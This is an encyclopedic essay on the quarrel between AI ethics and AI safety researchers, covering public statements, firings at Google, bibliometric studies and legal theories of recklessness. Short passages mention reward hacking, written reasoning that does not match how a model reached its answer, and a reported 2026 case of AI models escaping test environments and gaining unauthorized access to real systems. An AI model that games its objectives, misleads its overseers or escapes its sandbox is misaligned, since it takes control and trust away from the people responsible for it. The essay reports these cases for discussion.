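# Dismissing AI Ethics as a Form of Recklessness: The Case for Taking Present AI Harms Seriously

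## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics and AI safety are communities of researchers and advocates who try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. AI ethics focuses on the harms that deployed AI systems already cause people, who bears those harms, and who is accountable for them. AI safety focuses on keeping very capable AI under control and preventing catastrophe. Members of the two communities have argued for about ten years over which problems deserve attention and money. Some of them argue that dismissing present harms is reckless and makes later catastrophes more likely.

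### What each community studies

AI ethics is typically concerned with harms such as biased software. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, gives the example of a bank's software that offers a woman a lower credit card limit than a man with identical qualifications because it learned from biased data. Another typical concern is automated decisions that nobody can appeal, as when a claimant loses a benefit and no official can explain or undo the decision. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared papers from AI ethics and AI safety and found lack of recourse, facial recognition and racial disparity almost entirely in the ethics papers.

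AI safety researchers study failures of control. One is reward hacking, in which a system trained to score well on a measurable target finds a way to do so without doing the job its engineers intended. Another can occur when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the written steps do not match the process that produced the answer, a supervisor who reads them to check on the model learns little.

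AI ethics and AI safety grew out of different disciplines. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into an engineering agenda of five problems, including reward hacking. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort and money do the most good, strongly influenced the field. So did longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal morally. AI ethics draws instead on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its two main conferences date from 2018.

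Roytburg and Miller sum up the contrast as control against justice. In the credit card case, for example, a safety researcher would probably ask what objective the bank gave the software and why that objective differed from what the bank wanted. An ethics researcher would ask whose past decisions went into the data and who at the bank is accountable to the women it turned down. Both sets of questions are sensible and concern the same software, yet more than four in five collaborations in Roytburg and Miller's data stay within one community.

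The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" have stuck, though they are confusing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and that biased policing software is a safety matter for the people it affects.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Much of the literature describes the split as one between near-term and long-term issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that this label runs together four separate matters:

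- how advanced the AI systems in question are
- how soon their effects on society arrive, and how far into the future they reach
- how certain and well understood those effects are
- how extreme they are

Each is a matter of degree, and they can vary independently. For example, an algorithm already in use might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the field has neglected such cases because they don't fit into either the near-term or the long-term category.

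The label also makes people misread each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who argued against Bostrom by pointing to a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important it was to be working on the problem already, and whether such work could achieve anything.

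Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, object to the assumption that near-term and long-term issues are unrelated. They argue that the research directions, policies and collaborations people settle on now could shape later developments, so those who worry about the long term should follow them. People who work on immediate problems could in turn use the other group's forecasting. This matters for the charge of recklessness, because neglecting one set of issues could hardly bring on the other if they were unrelated. But a connection between two problems falls well short of proving that ignoring the first makes the second worse.

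The label "long-term" has also become less accurate. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, notes that until about 2021, estimates tended to put the point at which AI might rival humanity for control decades away, but many now put it less than ten years away. He proposes dropping the term. "Near-term" is also misleading because, as Bristow and colleagues observe, discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and the word can make those who work on it sound short-sighted. The terms "present harms" and "catastrophic risk" are clearer. Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or ruins people on a very large scale. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

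### How the quarrel became public

Complaints about the focus on superintelligence predate today's chatbots. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was new to the field, told an audience in Texas that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who recounts the remark, thinks it overstates the hostility, but by less than one would hope.

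Two public statements in 2023 brought the dispute into the newspapers. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Its signatories worried about "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, and also about propaganda and job losses. The research it cited included a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots".

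Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that it addressed none of the harms already under way: exploited workers and mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

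The word "none" was too strong, because the letter's signatories had asked for watermarking of synthetic media, auditing, and liability when AI causes harm. Gebru and colleagues endorsed the watermarking. But the letter does not mention exploited workers or the taking of data, which were central to the objection.

The second statement came two months later, in the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its single sentence ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, signed it. The center added that it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a critical essay published the next day, argues that focusing on extinction could worsen more likely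 dangers. It contends that the greatest risks of technology have so far come from people who use it to gather wealth and power, and that the executives who signed were well placed to do the same under the rules they were proposing.

Alarm about AI returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Researchers told Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for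 AI development to slow down*, that the leading companies were too intent on racing while safety fell behind. By the end of that week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

The old replies also returned. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks but held that AI was already causing harm and that constant doomsday talk had made matters worse. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, said the industry itself had imposed the extinction story. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, took a position between the two sides. He suspected that doomsday talk distracts from privacy violations, bias and the exploitation of workers, but he also worried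 that the danger may be real. He added that a neighbour who insists his basement project might blow up the street should be stopped whether or not he is right. Others, including Futrelle (2026) in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, turned the accusation on people who still dismiss the catastrophic risks.

In 2023, Gebru and colleagues could describe loss of control as hypothetical. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These incidents came nowhere near causing extinction, but they made it harder to dismiss all of AI safety as speculative.

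### The people who reject both communities

The dispute also has a third party, the accelerationists, who complicate it by wanting AI development to go faster. Häggström, who places his own work mostly on the safety side, names the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun as accelerationists. Their main fear is that excessive caution and regulation will slow or stop the benefits of AI, and they tend to favour letting companies race ahead.

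Häggström finds that people have proposed all three possible pairings of AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a critic of extinction talk (not the Margaret Mitchell of "Stochastic Parrots"), argued against two researchers who took existential risk seriously. Häggström would pair ethics with safety, since both want caution and accelerationists play down the worries of both. The writer Émile Torres instead groups safety with accelerationism. Torres argues that both descend from the same family of techno-optimistic movements, and that safety advocates will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe they can control it. Häggström rejects this view but concedes that some facts fit it, especially that the heads of the leading laboratories publicly endorse safety while continuing to race.

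A dismissive remark about algorithmic bias is weak evidence of what people in AI safety think unless we know who made it. An accelerationist who makes such a remark probably dismisses warnings about human extinction too.

### Three readings of the claim

Dismissal here means treating a reported harm as unworthy of attention without weighing the evidence, which is different from weighing the evidence and ranking the harm below others. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whom Häggström quotes, considers the replacement of humanity a more serious threat than discrimination. One may disagree with that ranking, but it is not a dismissal, because Hinton also says that discrimination needs urgent attention.

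The charge that dismissing AI ethics is reckless can mean at least three things. If a man knowingly drives for months with broken brake lights, one claim is that he is reckless every time he drives, whatever happens afterwards. A second is that he probably neglects his brakes as well, since he neglects his lights. A third is that months without an accident teach him that repairs can wait, and that this is why he later puts off fixing the brakes.

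Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial risk without adequate justification. Whether someone is reckless in dismissing AI ethics therefore depends on the size of the harm, what they knew about it and what reasons they had. A bank executive who has seen figures showing that the bank's software gives women unfairly low credit limits, and keeps it running for no good reason, could be reckless even if AI never causes a catastrophe. A researcher who has never come across such figures may be at fault for not looking, but is not reckless in this sense.

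**Dismissal as a symptom.** People and companies that dismiss present harms may also take more chances with catastrophic ones. A reliable correlation would be enough to make dismissal a warning sign, but it can't be assumed. A person can be careless about bias and extremely careful about loss of control, and much of the AI safety field consists of people who are very careful about loss of control. Margaret Mitchell's remark about privilege is partly relevant here, since it concerns who is in a position to ignore harms as well as which harms they ignore.

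The most ambitious reading is that dismissing present harms causes later carelessness. It is also the hardest to test, because testing it requires knowing whether a company that dismissed an earlier harm would have been more careful later if it had dealt with that harm. Fierce competition could lead a company to neglect both its credit model and its most dangerous research without one neglect causing the other.

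It matters in practice whether dismissing AI ethics causes recklessness or is only a symptom of it. Suppose a regulator forces a company to repair a biased credit model. Credit limits become fairer in either case. If dismissal is only a symptom, the regulator also loses a warning sign that the company is reckless. If it is a cause, the repair may also make the company more careful with its next, more powerful system.

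## How AI ethics gets dismissed, and how often

People dismiss AI ethics in at least four ways: they speak of it with contempt, rank it below other concerns without giving a reason, never mention it, or cut it from an institution's work. Critics of AI safety can point to examples of each, but several of the best-known examples look less clear-cut in context. Company managers and politicians, rather than AI safety researchers, made most of the decisions to cut AI ethics work.

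### Contempt

A computer scientist at Cornell wrote on social media that the field was starting to think seriously about bad outcomes, and mentioned a seminar on the ethical challenges of AI and a crowded talk by a labour economist. In a much-quoted reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety, said he expected "ethical" discussion to do net harm, as a "cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction from technical issues". He added that the ethics of bridge-building is not to let the bridge fall down and kill people, and that the hard part is knowing how.

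*Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, a forum post that reproduces the exchange, explains the reasoning behind the remark. The post concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across every domain. Yudkowsky thinks the developers of the first AGI should give it a modest task, such as making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, and make sure nothing else goes wrong. If the system is safe only when its developers have first settled what morality is, he thinks they have chosen a bad design and should start again. On this view, ethical discussion would use up attention without helping anyone control the system.

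One reader of the post objected that Yudkowsky was talking about the ethics of AGI, not the narrower systems already in use. That reading fits the strawberry argument, and if it is right, the remark had nothing to do with biased credit limits or wrongful benefit decisions. But a labour economist's talk is not obviously about AGI, and Yudkowsky, as the post quotes him, makes no exception for harms already under way. His tone is contemptuous, but the reply is a weaker example of dismissal than it first appears, because he gives an argument and attacks a kind of discussion rather than any reported harm.

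When Joy Buolamwini began testing how well commercial software analysed faces, people often asked her why she was focused on Black women, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). She was testing men and women of every skin tone, and she would ask why nobody put that question to the many researchers who had focused on white men. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru later reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for white men. Some of the people who asked were no doubt just curious, but the question still comes close to dismissal because it treats the harm as a niche interest before anyone has looked at the figures.

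Detroit police later arrested Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software wrongly matched them to suspects. Buolamwini had tested whether programs could tell men from women, not whether they could match faces, so the error rates she found don't carry over directly. But the arrests show how serious the effects of errors in such software can be.

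Bristow and colleagues cite others in AI safety who were blunter, describing the concerns of AI ethics as arguments about status or as politically one-sided "pet issues".

### Ranking without argument

On 2 May 2023, just after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, a CNN interviewer asked whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers such as Gebru. According to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, he answered that their concerns were "rather different" from his own, that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that theirs "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. A reader who suspected an omission in the transcript checked the recording and found the answer complete.

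Hinton argued for only one half of this comparison, though ranking the two requires support for both. Earlier in the interview he said that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and that AI would learn from people how to manipulate them. He offered nothing on the other half, such as how many people biased systems harm or how badly.

Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI group with Gebru, told Fortune (2023) that it was "a privilege" for Hinton to jump past discrimination, hateful language and nonconsensual pornography. She was also upset that he had kept quiet during his decade in a position of power at Google. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had said nothing about her departure because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

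The magazine also asked Hinton whether he stood by his ranking. He said he did, and in the same reply called discrimination urgent. Häggström accuses Gebru and Émile Torres of quoting that reply in a 2024 paper without its last 14 words, which are about urgency. The cut matters because it makes the ranking read like a dismissal. Hinton's CNN answer is easier to criticise, though even there he called Gebru's concerns less serious rather than unimportant.

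Part of the disagreement is over the word "existential", and both sides' claims can be true. Hinton uses "existentially" to refer to the survival of humanity. The Rolling Stone article replies that racism and sexism are existential too, in the sense that they can wreck the lives of the people they affect.

### Silence

People who ignore AI ethics leave little to quote, so insiders' accounts are useful. In an August 2022 thread of opinions about AI policy, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former policy director of OpenAI, wrote that some people who work on long-term policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate harms of AI, and that this was very alienating (Clark, 2022). Piper quoted him in the article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022), and added that people who work on alignment often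 don't know what problems the ethics researchers are studying.

Clark had promised one "spicy take" for every like he received, a format that doesn't encourage caution, and "some people" could mean very few. But he was criticising people whose worries he shares, so he had little reason to invent the problem. His three verbs also describe different faults. Someone who has never considered a harm is ignorant rather than reckless, whereas minimising a harm requires having at least heard of it.

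The same thread suggests another reason for silence. Clark wrote that about 95% of the immediate problems of AI policy come down to who has power under capitalism, and that "you literally can't do anything about it". A policy researcher who believed this might think biased hiring software is a serious wrong and still never mention it. Clark was not entirely consistent, though, since he also wrote that people talk so much about bias because it is at least somewhat tractable, in that one can measure it and audit for it.

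### Removal from an institution's work

Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 is the best-known case. She had co-written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper about large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. Fortune (2020) reported that Google asked her to withdraw the paper. By Gebru's account, it had already passed the company's usual approval process when she learned that all Google employees' names had to be removed. She offered to remove hers if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made such reviews more transparent in future. Otherwise, she said, she would consider resigning.

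Gebru then emailed a group of women colleagues, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling them to stop writing their documents because it made no difference. The email is the subject of Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Her employment at Google ended the next day. Google says she resigned, but she says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of AI research at Google, said that the paper surveyed valid concerns but ignored too much relevant research. If that was the real reason, Google did not dismiss the paper but considered it and found it inadequate. But Google had a commercial interest in the judgment, and Gebru could not tell whether anyone had weighed the evidence properly because she did not know who had judged her work.

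Google locked Mitchell out of its systems for five weeks, accused her of downloading files from them, and fired her in February 2021. Dean apologised to staff the same day for how the company had handled Gebru's exit, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Google never released the results of its investigation into that exit, but it changed how it handles research, diversity and departures. Gebru said that Google had fired her for asking for things and was now saying it should probably do some of them. She later founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which she discussed with The Markup.

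Google removed the two people who led its ethics research but kept the research area. The day before it fired Mitchell, it put ten teams working on ethics, fairness and accessibility under one vice president, Marian Croak, according to KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*.

Elon Musk went further at Twitter, eliminating its ethics team after he bought the company in 2022. The team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, had found that the site's image-cropping software favoured the faces of white women over those of people of colour. In an experiment on nearly two million accounts, it had also found that Twitter's algorithm amplified the political right more than the left. In Canada, for example, the boost was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. Chowdhury founded a nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, which helped lead an event in August 2023 where thousands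 of people looked for flaws in eight companies' chatbots.

Two larger companies made cuts the following year. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023 but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. It is hard to infer motives from such cuts, since Musk was dismissing about half of Twitter's staff at the time and Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs. It is more useful to ask whether anyone else in the company took over the work, and at Microsoft at least some of it continued elsewhere in the company.

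Governments have been more explicit. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It wanted the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. But it also set up a team there to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, a present harm. So the government was choosing among present harms as well as between present and future ones. Like Hinton on CNN, it ranked bias lower without saying how much damage bias does.

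US President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. It restricts federal agencies to language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas it objects to. Yet the order is itself a complaint about biased AI, and one of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, recommended deleting references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. This is probably the clearest case of dismissal here, because the plan did not assess how much harm misinformation does before proposing to delete the references to it.

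We can learn little about the AI safety community from these decisions, because managers and politicians made them, often for reasons unrelated to extinction risk. Musk is the closest to an exception, since within months of closing Twitter's ethics team he backed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

### How often papers engage with the other field

Individual cases can't show how common dismissal is. To study the question, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 research papers. They included all 1,775 papers published at the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. AI safety has no comparable conference, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

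They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, meaning how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions. The other was for integration, meaning how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
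| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Only 163 fell into the other three modes, and 32 of those were confrontational (26 from ethics and 6 from safety).

The scores are only moderately reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they then read its explanations and changed their own scores if persuaded. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures partly reflect how persuasive the explanations were. They also checked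 only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers that the model had first classified as disengaged. If even 1% of those 3,300 were misclassified, about 34 papers would change category, which is a lot compared with 163.

These errors could not overturn the main result that papers in one field rarely discuss the other in any depth. But that result doesn't show that either field dismisses the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, yet their scoring can't detect a refusal. A paper on how image classifiers handle noisy data counts as disengaged if it never mentions AI ethics, even though it has no reason to.

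Ethics papers are also less likely to mention the other field. About 75% of them never refer to AI safety, while 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics. If silence proved contempt, AI ethics would be the more contemptuous field. Among papers that do refer to the other field, 5.5% of the ethics papers confront it, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers.

Papers in the "confrontation" category can still engage with the other side's claims. One of the ethics papers there does so by arguing that fears of losing control of AI presume a level of functioning that deployed systems often lack, though this may no longer be a good argument. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a model label the stances that the 163 papers took on particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 stances it recorded, about 71% were endorsements and 26% were qualified acceptance. Only 1.4%, or about 17, rejected a risk as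 overstated or a remedy as inadequate. Nobody checked these labels independently, but they suggest that researchers who discuss the other field in print seldom deny that its problems exist.

Published papers are a poor place to look for contempt because reviewers and editors tend to remove it. Yudkowsky made his remark on social media and Hinton made his on television, so these data would not include either remark, or anything said in a meeting at Google.

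### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration instead. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, selected those that used any of 216 keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers, and built a network linking any two authors who had written a paper together. They included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse.

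Roytburg and Miller's headline figure is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. If safety and ethics authors paired up at random, the figure would be about 50%, so the separation is real. But 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, and the 83.1% seems to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are within their own field. Those two numbers yield exactly 83.1% if collaborations involving mixed authors are excluded. The figure therefore describes only the half of the network that keeps to one field. The other half don't necessarily all connect the two fields, because a single stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed.

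Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the fields depend on very few people. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but their results concern authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the labels "safety" and "ethics" are shuffled at random among the same authors, the top 5% still lie on 86.4% of these paths. The division between the fields therefore adds very little to the network's dependence on a few prolific people.

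Another of their tests gives better evidence of distance between the two fields. They counted the pairs of authors linked by a chain of at most five collaborations. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were linked, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers were linked, so a typical ethics researcher is no further from the safety researchers than from the rest of AI ethics.

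None of this measures attitudes. People write papers with colleagues in the same department, who trained in the same methods and go to the same conferences. Someone can read and admire another field's work for years without co-writing a paper with anyone in it.

### Problems that both fields study

Silence is more telling when two groups are working on the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

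- systems whose workings nobody can interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements for what a system should do
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- a lack of openness about training data
- systems that fail when conditions differ from those they were trained on
- malicious use

The two fields usually approach these differently. With benchmarks, for instance, ethics researchers tend to ask whether a test reveals unfair outcomes, while safety researchers tend to ask whether it reveals dangerous abilities or poor performance. Both have found that tests often fail to measure what they are supposed to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider this the best opportunity for joint work, because about three quarters of the engaged papers from each field discuss what it takes to support a claim that a system is safe.

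Both fields also try to work out what people value and how to get AI systems to respect it, and on this topic they do engage with each other. About a third of the papers in the bridging and confrontational modes deal with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. Some researchers use a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, to ask whose values a system should follow. Others object that people's values conflict too much to combine into a single target.

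Ignoring the other field can do practical damage. According to one paper in the collection, methods for making language models less toxic have also biased them against marginalised groups. An engineer who measured only toxicity would have seen an improvement and missed the bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for systematic study of how the two fields' safeguards interact and who suffers when they conflict. Among the papers that engage with the other field, they also found only six on whether individually safe AI systems remain safe when many of them interact.

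In the same data, papers that engage with the other field are more likely than disengaged papers to name discrimination and related harms as a risk (42–50%, against 35%) but less likely to work on methods for making systems fairer (18–25%, against 30%). These differences are not statistically significant. If they hold up, they would suggest that some researchers acknowledge discrimination but leave the work of reducing it to others, which falls short of dismissal but might still frustrate an ethics researcher.

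### Hostility in both directions

Much of the open hostility comes from the ethics side. Bristow and colleagues list critics who have called the concerns of AI safety a fetish, a pseudo-religion and fearmongering. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker describing existential risk as a "ghost story". Chowdhury and her colleagues call large language models "spicy autocorrect", a description that has held up poorly. Clark wrote that raising alignment problems in public was like signing up to be pelted with rotten vegetables or called a bigot. Some of these remarks are dismissals by the same definition used for dismissals of AI ethics, since they ridicule a reported danger instead of weighing the evidence for it.

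Ethics researchers have had more serious reasons for anger than being insulted. Bristow and colleagues note that some lost out professionally for raising algorithmic harms, often at companies that now spend heavily on AI safety concerns, or at least say they care about them.

Häggström reports that people in AI safety "pretty much never" tell him that the work of AI ethicists annoys them. They are annoyed at being told to stop talking about extinction. He had planned to write about a symmetrical quarrel, but changed his mind when he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. His sympathies are with AI safety, but the figures on confrontational papers support his finding. His evidence is good on hostility but much weaker on neglect, because a researcher who never thinks about AI ethics has no annoyance to express. Clark was complaining about such researchers,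 and they would seem friendly to Häggström.

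## When disregarding a harm is reckless

Ignoring a known harm is different from never having heard of it, but some cases fall in between. For example, a manager might forbid a test for bias to avoid learning the result. Criminal law has separate names for these faults, and moral philosophers have argued about how much blame each deserves.

### The legal test

The best-known American definition of recklessness comes from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote for states to adapt. It sets out four kinds of fault. People act purposely if they aim at a result, and knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or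 reasonable person would behave in the same situation. Oregon's version, in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Definitions Intentional Knowing Reckless* (2025), is nearly the same but explicitly requires a reckless person to be aware of the risk.

A risk can be substantial without being unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the Code's Reporter, who led its drafting. A surgeon who knows an operation will very likely kill the patient is not reckless in performing it if the surgeon reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance.

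The Reporter also admitted that no wording could settle which risks are unjustifiable without begging the question. A jury has to consider the risk, the person's purpose and what the person knew, then decide whether to condemn the conduct. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a company's decision and still disagree about whether it was reckless.

### Negligence and wilful ignorance

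Negligent people don't notice the risk, which is why the Hawaii commentary treats negligence as the least blameworthy of the four faults. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, applies the difference between negligence and recklessness to companies that use AI. A company is negligent if it trains a diagnostic system mostly on one demographic group and never sets up tests on other groups. A self-driving car company is reckless if its own simulations show that its vision system often fails in winter and it sends the cars out in snow anyway.

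Perrier adds that releasing a high-stakes system without any testing is evidence of recklessness. It is good evidence of a gross deviation, but negligent companies also commit gross deviations. Showing recklessness would also require evidence that someone at the company realised the system might be dangerous.

People can also deliberately avoid learning about a harm. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and the US Supreme Court ruled on it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). As Perrier explains, the fact must be highly probable and the defendant must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In one of Perrier's examples, a data scientist notices signs of a serious side effect in a drug trial and wants to run a simple test. Her manager, who fears losing the drug's approval, orders her to stick to the agreed analysis. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware that something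 is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless they believe it is false. Wilful ignorance can therefore be a more serious fault than recklessness.

Perrier proposes a way to measure how easily a company could have found something out. Each available method of checking gets a score:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + T/\tau} \times (1 - \varepsilon)$$

Here *T* is the expected time the check takes, *τ* is a reference time that suits the context, and *ε* is the check's error rate. If a bias test takes one hour and is wrong 5% of the time, and the reference time is 100 hours, the score is about 0.94. A score near 1 means the company could easily have found out. It doesn't show that anyone chose to remain ignorant, so a court would still need evidence like the manager's order.

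### When the doubt is about morality

The legal definitions mostly concern doubt about facts, such as whether a bank's software gives women lower credit limits than equally qualified men. But an executive could accept that it does and still doubt that this is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be reckless to risk being morally mistaken.

In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) argues that people can be to blame for taking such a chance. He imagines Douglas, who has tried hard to work out whether pigs have the kind of moral status that would make it wrong to eat them, and can't decide. Douglas has other food he would enjoy, but he kills a pig because he likes the taste. Guerrero blames him for killing the pig while unsure, with no weighty moral reason to do so, and not for being unsure. This principle doesn't apply directly to AI ethics, because nobody doubts the moral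 status of a bank's customers.

In another of Guerrero's examples, Jack wants to know whether anyone is inside an abandoned house because he is counting the town's residents, while Jill wants to know because she is about to demolish it. Jack can just knock, put his head round the door and shout, but Jill may have to search every room twice. How much people must find out depends on what they are about to do, so Jill can be blameworthy for ignorance that would be innocent in Jack. By this reasoning, a bank has a much stronger duty to test its credit software than a researcher who only writes about credit.

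Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, describes Frank, the dean of a medical school, who must choose between two research plans. All ten of his ethics advisers approve of plan B, but four of them think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank picks plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork. Moller thinks this is wrong even though the majority may well be right about plan A. But Moller also thinks that other considerations can outweigh a moral risk, since otherwise a remote chance of some trivial wrong could oblige us to ruin our lives. The strength of the reason depends on at least five things:

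- how likely the act is to be wrong
- how wrong it would be
- what it would cost to refrain
- how far the person is responsible for facing the choice at all
- whether refraining carries moral risks of its own

The fourth tends to count against companies, which usually face such choices because they decided to build the product. The fifth can count in their favour, for example if withholding a medical system would leave patients without help.

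In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) rejects this approach. She accepts that factual doubt matters. For example, a police officer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets should not practise her shooting. But Harman denies that moral doubt usually matters in the same way. In her example, Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught his son, but after hearing a speaker he thinks there is a 10% chance that teaching women to drive is gravely wrong. Moral caution would seem to require Bob to break his promise, but Harman thinks he should keep it.

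Her main argument is that if people's moral beliefs determine how they ought to act, then someone certain of a false moral view is blameless for acting on it. She thinks such people are often to blame, though she offers plausible support for this premise rather than a proof. A reply, *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, argues that a theory of moral caution can avoid the implications she objects to.

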